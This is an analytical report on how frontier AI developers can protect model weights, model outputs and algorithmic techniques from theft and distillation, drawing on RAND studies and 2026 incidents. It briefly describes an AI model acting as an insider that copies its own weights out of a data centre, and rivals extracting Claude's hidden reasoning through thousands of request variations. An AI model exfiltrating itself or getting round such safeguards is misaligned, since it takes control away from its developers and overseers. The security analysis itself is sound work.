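A hardware limit on how much data can leave works the same way however clever the intruder is. Confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's operator while the chip processes it, is more fragile. RAND's experts overwhelmingly recommended it for protecting weights. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an attacker exploited a software flaw at the AI company NEAR AI and could have observed customers' requests inside such a protected environment. The company explained that confidential computing does not protect against a flaw in the software running inside it.

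The model itself may also be a threat. Thiergart recommends treating AI systems in a data centre as a new kind of insider, because they work close to the weights and may act against their developer's wishes. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a human thief for weeks would delay a model copying itself out for just as long.

### What a thief gets and what stays behind

A thief can use a stolen model immediately if they know its architecture, and RAND notes that they may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The file reveals part of the design, such as the number and width of the network's layers.

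Thiergart points out that a thief can also remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The developer cannot monitor use of the stolen copy, ban an account from using it or withdraw it. A rival developer can train the stolen model further on its own data, or collect as many of the model's answers as it wants without being cut off.

However, the weights do not show which data the developer chose, in what order it trained on them, which experiments failed or how it kept a huge training run stable. A rival may be able to guess some of this, but it can't simply repeat the process at a larger scale to make the next model, which the developer's team is already working on.

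The thief also needs compute to run the model. Holding one copy of a 2-terabyte model takes at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal group could rent that many, and a state could run thousands of copies for its own intelligence work. A rival would need far more chips to serve a mass market, so export controls on chips limit what it can do with stolen weights but do not prevent the theft.

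### How fast stolen weights lose their value

Stolen weights are most valuable while no similar model is available for free. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of about four months on general benchmarks. A thief who took the leading model on the day of its release would have had a better model than the free alternatives for roughly that long. If breaking in and copying the weights took two months, half of that lead would have passed before the thief could use the model. A model stolen before release keeps its value for longer, by the length of time the developer had been holding it back.

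The same reasoning applies to a rival laboratory. Suppose it is four months behind and steals the leader's newest model on the day the leader finishes it. Its lag falls to zero. The leader keeps improving its models, but the rival can't improve on the stolen one because it doesn't have the recipe. Four months later, the rival's own research reaches the level of the stolen model, and it is four months behind again. To stay level, it would have to steal every new model.

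This simple picture somewhat understates the rival's gain, since the rival could use the stolen model's answers and what it learns about the design to speed up its own work. The picture still suggests that an ordinary theft advances a rival by months rather than years, and that fully protecting the weights would preserve a lead of about the same length.

A stolen model's dangerous skills may stay valuable longer than its general ability. According to *AI #192*, by the blogger thezvi, Moonshot AI said it had deliberately made its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro less skilled at hacking than its methods allowed. The company plans to raise the level gradually. If other open-weight developers do the same, someone who wants a model for hacking can't count on getting an equivalent for free a few months later, and so has more reason to steal one.

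A model that could automate AI research would be a much bigger exception. The thief would still lack the recipe, but the model could run the experiments needed to work one out and then design its own successor. The thief would therefore get better models over time instead of being left with an outdated one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival is four months of ordinary progress behind when the leader builds a model that triples the speed of research. Over the next three months, the leader makes nine months of ordinary progress and the rival makes three, so the gap grows from four months to ten. If the rival steals the model at the start and can use it equally well, its research speed also triples and the gap stays at four months. A rival with less compute could run fewer copies and experiments, so it would probably still fall further behind, but more slowly than without the theft.

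The developer would need its protection in place before it trained such a model. If RAND's five-year estimate is right, the strongest measures would be ready around 2029 at the earliest, and only if serious work on them began in 2024. A government that imposed strict secrecy only after a model's abilities were obvious would be too late to protect that model, and would protect the next one instead.

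### The public record of thefts

There is no publicly confirmed case of hackers or spies taking a frontier model's weights from the company that trained it. RAND counts one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Both leaks began with people who had permission to hold the weights. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared on file-sharing networks about a week after the company began offering them to approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

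Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters, autumn 2026) that there are few known cases of stolen weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' answers. Representative Ro Khanna had asked five American developers for data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally, so Congress evidently did not have a complete list.

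The public record would look much the same if a state had stolen model weights and kept quiet. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of never became public. A company that discovered a theft might not announce it. The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against frequent theft by criminals, who tend to sell what they take or demand a ransom for it, but it is little evidence against theft by states.

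Criminals have come close to this kind of material. In October 2026 hackers twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they took datasets and other AI-related data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, adds that in some cases they gained access to partially built models. These were customers' projects, not a frontier laboratory's weights. In the second breach the attackers entered through an outside cloud provider.

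According to thezvi, security testers got into Anthropic's internal messaging system in a similar way that month, through flaws in other companies' products. The system holds no weights, but it probably holds many discussions of how to train them. Both break-ins fit RAND's warning that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

### Weights that developers release

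Once a developer publishes a model's weights, securing particular copies of them has no value, according to RAND. The developer can't undo the release, because anyone can keep the file and pass it on. Secrecy can then protect only what the developer has not published, such as the training data and the methods.

Open-weight releases are common, and the strongest come from outside American control. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap and perform near the frontier. It regards their release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. No American secrecy law could stop a company in China from publishing its own weights.

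Congress could forbid American developers to publish their model weights, but some of the largest developers would oppose a ban. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, and OpenAI signed it too, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. A ban would also do little for secrecy as long as American open-weight models trail Chinese ones, because foreign rivals could download something better from China. It would begin to matter if an American company wanted to publish a model better than any already available.

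## Learning from a model's answers

Distillation works even if a developer guards its weights perfectly, because the developer sells the model's answers. A good answer to a hard problem often contains the steps as well as the result, so a rival that trains on those answers can pick up skills that took the developer a lot of compute to create.

The word originally meant something narrower. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In strict distillation, as Epoch AI explains, a smaller "student" model learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training reduces the quantity

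$$-\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log q(v)$$

at each position in the text. A rival that has only the text can reduce just −log *q*(*v*\*), where *v*\* is the token the teacher happened to write.

A developer can hide the probabilities from its customers, but it has to show them the text. The teacher picks *v*\* roughly according to *p*, so over enough answers the rival's quantity averages out to the strict quantity. A rival that sees only text can therefore learn much the same thing, but it needs more answers.

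### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In early 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek used R1 to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
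|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller students lose much of R1's ability, and more on some tests than on others. The 7-billion-parameter model is within five points of R1 on MATH but more than twenty points behind on GPQA. The smallest model's GPQA score is not far above the 25% that guessing would earn on four-option questions. Epoch AI's author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of skills. The table shows how close the students came to R1, but it leaves out the Qwen models' scores before this training, so readers can't tell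 from it how much R1's answers added.

The training set was small, at about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI classes the experiment as strict distillation in one of its notes, but a set of written examples fits the loose kind better. If the students did see R1's probabilities, a rival with only text would probably do somewhat worse. The experiment also overstates how well the method would work on closed models, because DeepSeek could read all of R1's reasoning, whereas closed developers hide much of theirs.

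Distillation trains a "student" model on another model's answers. Epoch AI estimates how much compute this saves by working out how much pretraining, the long first stage of training, an ordinary model needs to match the student's score. Students needed several times less on GPQA and orders of magnitude less on MATH. So wide a gap suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability. The evidence on broader ability is thinner. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI "weakly" concludes that a copier can save several-fold in compute across a broad set of skills, though probably not tenfold.

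### What the copier still has to do

A student model has to be capable before it learns from another model's answers. The Qwen models were pretrained on trillions of tokens before they were trained on R1's answers, and a rival has to pay for its own pretraining.

Training on a model's answers also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that reasoning across many kinds of task typically requires this kind of trial and error on a large scale. A rival copying the model must still build the practice environments and run the training, though it can lower the cost by having a stronger model write tasks and grade attempts.

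Finally, student models may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. A rival that collects answers to mathematics and coding problems gets a model that is good at those problems. The mini models often recall facts less well than their teachers.

### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese developers used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction and collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax, one of the three, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports larger campaigns and additional companies.

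| Accused developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu AI | none | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

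(In June Anthropic had told senators about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports. That count covers part of the same period, so it should not be added to the 151 million.)

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's exchanges in the February disclosure came to perhaps 100 billion tokens, 25 times the training set in the R1 experiment. But not every exchange became training data. Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

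Other developers have published less. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI described a move from only collecting reasoning to longer processes that also include cleaning the data and training on preferences. Google reported one campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. OpenAI later said it had stopped an effort to extract hidden reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot AI, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

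Nobody outside these companies has publicly verified the volumes or the attributions. Anthropic traced accounts through network addresses, payment patterns and other records that only it and its partners hold. It also competes with the companies it accuses and favours the export controls that limit them.

The US government has endorsed the accusations without settling the question. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI, and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The section on DeepSeek lists models and skills but no traffic records, and some of its dates are inconsistent. It includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the sources for a campaign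 that it says ended in mid-2025 and trained R1, which came out months before GPT-5. The claim about strategy is also hard to reconcile with how much compute MiniMax and Zhipu AI use for their own experiments.

Most of the accused companies have not replied in public. Moonshot AI declined to comment on the advisory, but had earlier told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 improved because of a new architecture, not distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the American charges "groundless" and a double standard, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

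The complaint about a double standard has some basis. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so nobody needed false accounts to use it.

The best evidence from outside the dispute is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which The Straits Times ran in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The review found that Chinese companies and universities routinely use American models to make training data. This makes the accusations more plausible in general, but it does not confirm any of Anthropic's numbers.

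So far Washington has mostly issued warnings. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of industrial-scale distillation, but conceded that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Commerce officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in July and got no firm commitment. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American technology. By mid-October the government had not put any company on the list for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

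### Hiding the reasoning and screening accounts

Classification cannot protect answers that a company sells to millions of people, but developers can make the answers less useful to rivals and look for accounts used to collect them.

Hiding a model's reasoning removes the most valuable part of the data. Customers see a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version. But Anthropic found that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had got Claude to reproduce its hidden reasoning. Another laboratory tried over twelve thousand variations of its requests. Most failed, but it used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since added further protection, and its rivals will presumably look for ways around that too.

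Even if a developer hid a model's reasoning perfectly, it would still have to give customers the answers. A customer who pays for a working program has to receive it, and a rival can train on such programs without knowing how the model arrived at them.

Developers can also give suspected copiers worse answers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the agencies' suggestions, which include providing shallower reasoning or quietly switching the user to a weaker model. An honest customer under suspicion would then pay for worse answers without knowing it. The agencies add that Chinese developers already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such measures.

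Developers also screen accounts for signs of copying, such as running day and night or reaching usage limits at once, and Anthropic may require suspicious users to prove who they are. Screening is difficult because a copier needs relatively few exchanges. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million a day, so it could have gathered as many examples as the R1 experiment used in about seven hours. A defence that blocked 99% of a 151-million-exchange campaign would still let 1.5 million through, almost twice as many as the R1 experiment used. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

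Screening also misses answers that rivals buy second-hand. Some resellers save and sell their customers' conversations with American models. Anthropic found such transcripts in training data at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. The customers may have been ordinary users with no link to any laboratory, so their behaviour would not look suspicious.

These defences seem to slow rivals down. In November unnamed sources blamed safeguards against distillation for part of the delay in releasing Zhipu AI's GLM-5.5, and said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot AI too, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American limits on renting chips took effect the same month, so it is hard to judge how much of the slowdown the safeguards caused. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards mainly hurt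 updates between major releases, which depend on later-stage training, while the chip limits hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, better screening would delay these updates more than it would delay new flagship models.

### Choosing customers or not selling

A developer can limit sales of its best model to customers it has approved. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. It may have missed some, and thieves can steal approved customers' login details or saved conversations. Still, a short list of known customers is much easier to monitor than an open market.

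Rivals can still train on the models that remain on general sale, including other developers' models, so this restriction protects only the difference between the developer's best model and its best public one. According to Anthropic, Zhipu AI gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable 5 because of its safeguards, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model.

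Secrecy would close this route completely only if the developer and every other developer with a comparable model refused to sell any access. Even then, rivals would keep the answers they had already collected.

A leader that stops selling access to its model loses revenue that helps to pay for compute. According to Epoch AI, AI companies were not yet profitable in April 2026, mainly because research costs so much, so they have no surplus to make up the loss. The formula for the lag, *g*<sup>*L*</sup> = *r*/*c*, gives a rough break-even point. Suppose that training on the leader's answers makes a rival's compute three times as efficient, in line with the several-fold estimate. Ending sales then divides *c* by three, and if effective compute grows tenfold a year, the lag grows by almost six months. But if the lost revenue halves the leader's compute, *r* also halves and the lag grows by only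 about two months. If the leader loses two-thirds of its compute, the lag does not grow.

A government could avoid part of this loss by paying for the compute itself, so a state project could give up sales more easily than a company could. Private investors might also cover the loss for a while. Either way, the leader's former customers could still take their money to a rival that sells access, and the rival could spend it on compute.

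## How algorithmic insights leak and what it takes to hold them

A developer that secured its weights and sold no model outputs could still lose the techniques behind its models, because its researchers know these techniques and discuss them at work every day. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a plan for protecting such techniques, as a companion to RAND's earlier plan for weights.

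Their definition of an algorithmic insight covers working code and the idea behind it, but not weights, raw data or general knowledge that is already public. Knowing what does not work also matters, because it lets a rival skip failed experiments.

The researchers sort insights by the stage at which a developer uses them. Pretraining and training-time insights improve the model while the developer is building it. Examples are a new network design, a better way to clean data, and a scaling law, which predicts how performance rises with compute. These insights have brought large and lasting gains, and many people on a research team often need to know them. Post-training insights improve a model that already exists. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give the answers people prefer. Inference insights make a finished model run more cheaply or answer better,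 for example by having it reason in writing before it answers.

The type of insight affects who can benefit from a leak. A new pretraining method is of little direct use to anyone who can't afford to train a large model. Post-training and inference techniques are relatively cheap to apply, so a small team could use a leaked one to improve a downloaded open-weight model.

### What makes an insight hard to keep

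Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that determine how easily an insight leaks: its size, the number of people who need access to it, the medium that holds it, and how much outsiders can observe. Two more properties, how well the insight transfers to other systems and how long it stays valuable, affect how much a thief would want it.

An algorithmic insight could be a tuning trick that a researcher can explain in a sentence, such as which parts of the network should learn faster than the rest. It could also be a complete training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code.

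| Property | One-sentence trick | Training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Anyone can remember it and repeat it | Nobody can memorise it, so a thief needs the files |
| Access | A few researchers at first, then everyone who adjusts training settings | Many engineers and support staff |
| Medium | Heads, messages, slides, one line in a settings file | Code, manuals and the habits of the engineers who run it |
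| Observability | Very low if the trick leaves no trace in the model's answers | Low, though answers and response times may hint at the model's design |
| Transferability | High if it works on most networks | Lower, because the code fits one developer's machines |
| Shelf life | Until a rival happens to try the same thing | Longer as a whole, although parts of it go out of date |

The pipeline looks much safer than an insight that fits in a sentence, because it is too long to pass on in conversation, but its size does almost nothing to prevent copying. At about 40 bytes a line, the code takes up 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights. With outgoing traffic limited to 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy those weights but only two seconds to copy the code.

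The same insight can also exist in several forms at once. A spy who wants a training recipe can copy the code, steal the manual or get an engineer to explain it, so the researchers don't prescribe a separate set of defences for each type of insight.

The researchers see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, is a compact idea, and participants in the study's workshop said that insights like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some ideas can spread without a leak, because once a developer sells a reasoning model, outsiders can see that it reasons before answering and start working out how.

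### What the experts feared most

Twenty experts contributed to the study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by filling in worksheets separately. They judged which attacks were feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker and which defences would work. The researchers turned yes-or-no judgements into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

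The resulting list has 44 ways to attack. RAND had already described 38 of them in its work on weights. The six new ones matter mainly because people can communicate an insight:

- drawing an insight out of an employee in conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- reading it over somebody's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives insights away

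The experts consistently ranked human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, as the biggest threat. It includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and job candidates planted by a rival. But much of their worry was about employees who say too much at a conference or over a drink without meaning to betray anyone. Researchers tend to value openness, so a spy's technical question can pass for ordinary professional interest.

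Several attacks seemed feasible even for amateurs, whom RAND describes as roughly one person with several days and up to $1,000. An amateur can look for exposed passwords and badly configured systems, trick an employee into granting access, approach a former employee, or slip malicious code into open-source software that the developer uses. These attacks rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat an earlier RAND finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contain unprotected passwords, keys or similar secrets.

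A developer's own AI tools can cause leaks too. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may explain a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

The scores are less reliable than they look. A score built from yes-or-no answers shows how many experts thought an attack was feasible, not how often it would succeed. The published list of participants' specialties includes three specialists in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. That mix may have raised human intelligence attacks in the ranking, and it left few people who could say from experience how much strict rules would slow research. The workshop also took place more than a year before publication, and AI models became much better at hacking in the meantime. The warnings about exposed passwords and careless settings are better supported, because there is a long public record of such breaches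 at ordinary companies.

### The recording device at OpenAI

Ten weeks after RAND published the study, OpenAI discovered an apparent case of insider surveillance. On 30 September 2026, its staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. In October, the Justice Department charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, with intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty.

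Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, executives often used the room to discuss proprietary research and product plans, and Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) describes the equipment as a thumb-sized circuit board with a camera sensor, a microphone and a memory card slot.

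Prosecutors later said that Alfozan had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times. The complaint dates the installation of the recorder to about 28 September, two days before OpenAI found it. Those two days could account for only 48 hours of recordings, so if both allegations are right, most of the recording happened earlier and nobody noticed.

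Prosecutors also say that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, one of OpenAI's own AI tools, about the company's meetings with Saudi officials and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. If so, Codex may have been a source of information as well as the microphone, much as the RAND study had warned.

There is little evidence that any algorithmic insight leaked in the case of Alfozan, who is accused of planting a recording device in a meeting room. OpenAI said it had no sign that anyone had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to Dnews' *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*. Asianet Newsable reported that Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case as proof of how far people will go to overtake the United States but did not call it state-sponsored. Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an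 overcurious tinkerer.

In mid-November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. But on 24 November they told the court they had found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. Judge Alex Tse still said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered his release that day on a $1 million bond.

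The next day prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody because of his ties to Saudi officials. They were due to argue the request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that the defence plans to ask for a delay. He faces up to five years in prison. Because the charge concerns the act of recording, the trial could end without settling whether the recordings held anything a rival could use.

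### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match five insight security levels to the same five classes of attacker that RAND used for model weights. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels and those RAND recommends for weights at that level. A developer can still aim for different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

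| Level | Some of the measures it adds for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private copies of AI tools for internal tests, software that detects intruders | Hardly any |
| 2 | Encrypted devices, access by job role, security training, exit procedures for leavers | Small |
| 3 | Secrecy labels on documents, formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices or removable drives | Noticeable |
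| 4 | Networks with no outside connection, shielded and soundproof rooms, searches at the exit, strict rules on foreign travel | Severe |
| 5 | Cleared staff, isolated buildings, no remote work, travel bans, living quarters on site | Security takes priority even when work stops |

Ordinary good practice ends at level 2. The experts largely agreed on what level 2 should include, and most developers of advanced AI may already do it. Level 3 resembles the rules at defence contractors. Employees must clear their desks, their computers restrict copying and screenshots, and security staff watch for unusual behaviour. A company can do all this without government help.

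At level 4 the rules begin to affect employees' private lives. Staff must report certain relationships, submit publications for review, and work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. The company requires them to take holidays, partly because irregularities tend to surface when the person who usually does the job is away. It may plant false information to trace leaks. Researchers also lose any AI coding assistant that runs on somebody else's computers, a serious loss at a company where AI writes much of the code.

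Some level 4 measures address the kind of device found at OpenAI. A company at that level would ban outside devices from secure research areas, scan its network for unknown devices and search people as they left. But an executive conference room may not count as a secure research area, so the company would first have to recognise that executives discuss insights there.

Level 5 resembles a secret weapons programme. Researchers would work on the most sensitive insights only in approved, physically hardened buildings, and some might have to live there. The developer would buy equipment for different projects through separate suppliers, so that a state that tampered with one supply chain would not automatically compromise every project. The buildings can take years to construct and accredit, and may need the government's cooperation. A government that suddenly classified a laboratory's research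 would therefore have the legal power to punish leaks well before the laboratory had suitable buildings to work in.

### Compartments and their cost

All five levels rely mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing the research so that no one person or system holds all of it. At level 2 this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. At level 3 each compartment gets a code name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. At level 4 encryption and the computers' operating systems enforce the divisions, so even an administrator in one compartment can't read another's files. At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments.

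The aim is to limit what a single spy can take. If a foreign intelligence service gets an agent hired, the agent should have access to only one area of research, not the whole recipe for a model.

A rough calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose *n* people know a secret, and each has the same small chance *p* of giving it away in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The average time in years until the first leak is then about

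$$T \approx \frac{1}{np}$$

If *p*, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year, is one in a thousand, a secret shared by 1,000 people lasts about a year on average, and one shared by 50 people lasts about 20 years. The formula assumes that people leak independently, which makes these estimates too optimistic. One hacked server can expose a secret however few people were meant to know it, and spies will concentrate on the people who know the most. The formula also ignores what a rival could work out from the product.

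AI research is hard to divide in this way. A researcher designing a network may need to know how colleagues prepared the data, and may spot a problem only after seeing both the design and the data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the level 5 ban on crossing compartments particularly challenging for this reason. The ban also makes it more likely that one team will repeat an experiment that has already failed for another, because neither can see the other's results.

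The experts disagreed sharply about whether such measures are worth it. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings justify their cost, while most with a background in intelligence thought them essential against states. On rules that hurt productivity, both sides mostly agreed that strict security would be expensive and that states were a threat. They differed over how much a given company's insights are worth, which the study does not try to estimate.

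Supporters of strict security can answer part of the objection that it slows research by arguing for a common government standard. An American developer that alone accepted rules slowing its research by 10% would lose ground to its American competitors, so it has a commercial reason to refuse. If all of them accepted the same rules, none would lose ground to another, and together they might lose less to foreign rivals than they would through leaks. This argument works for a 10% slowdown, but nobody has measured how much security at level 4 or 5 would slow an AI laboratory, and the slowdown could be several times larger.

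### Whether a few dozen people can keep a secret

The optimistic case for secrecy begins with the idea that, even if thousands work at a laboratory, perhaps only dozens need to know exactly how a particular breakthrough works. The developer could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. By the rough formula above, cutting the number who know from 1,000 to 50 would make a secret last twenty times as long.

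A secret can survive even if it takes little time to explain. Quantitative trading firms, which use computers to find profitable trades, are a popular example. Their employees could reportedly explain enough in an hour to wipe out a firm's advantage, yet some firms have kept theirs for years.

The comparison with trading firms is encouraging, but it overstates how well AI developers can keep secrets. People cite the trading firms that still have an advantage, and a firm whose strategy leaked may have shrunk or closed without anyone learning why. Trading firms also have little reason to publish their methods, and many pay departing staff not to join competitors for a while. They mainly have to protect their secrets from other firms. A leading AI laboratory has to expect attempts by foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more on a single secret than most companies would and do not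 worry about being sued.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more pessimistic about sealing insights off, and consider complete isolation extremely difficult and "possibly even infeasible". A developer can rule out whole categories of attack by keeping weights only on its servers, never on a laptop, but it can't confine a technique this way because people have to understand it in order to use it. They still expect that practical steps could substantially reduce the risk of leaks.

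Much of the apparent conflict between the optimists and RAND comes from their different standards for secrecy. The optimists need a secret to last only long enough to matter, while RAND doubts that it can be sealed off completely. Ordinary security can protect an insight that stays valuable for only six months. One that would stay valuable for ten years needs far stronger protection, and rivals would have ten years to discover it independently. If they would discover it in two years anyway, security that could have kept it secret for twenty gives its owner at most two years' advantage.

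The optimistic estimate also depends heavily on *p*, each person's yearly chance of leaking, which nobody knows. If *p* is one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, a secret that 50 people share lasts about two years on average, not twenty. Security clearances and the threat of prison could lower the risk from people who would sell a secret. They would probably do less to stop a tired researcher from saying too much by accident, although training and fear of punishment would make some people more careful.

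The optimists' figure of a few dozen people applies to implementation details, and they concede that more people need to know the general idea. This distinction is useful for a training pipeline, because the developer can restrict the code to the engineers who run it, and a rival who hears a description still has months of engineering to do. For the one-sentence trick, however, the general idea is nearly the whole secret. Every colleague who needs it to make sensible decisions about the next model can also leak it, and if the developer told only a few dozen people, the others would have to work with worse methods.

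## Whether algorithmic secrets are worth more than compute

Strict protection would slow a laboratory's research, so it matters how much the protected techniques are worth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated their value in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He argued that within a few years American laboratories' techniques would matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. He therefore considered leaks of these techniques to China a much bigger problem than the one that export controls on chips address.

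### The claim of June 2024

Aschenbrenner estimated that better techniques cut the compute needed for a given performance by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year. He expected several orders of magnitude of such gains before AGI. He also expected American laboratories to be "years ahead" by default, and concluded that if they could defend their secrets, this "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute".

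He guessed that export controls had tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, and complained that American laboratories were leaking techniques worth about as much.

His second argument was about data. Developers were running out of text to train on, and he thought even far more compute would not produce a better model past this "data wall". Laboratories were looking for ways around it, including reinforcement learning and training data written by models. A rival that never learned the solution would be unable to build better models, however many chips it had.

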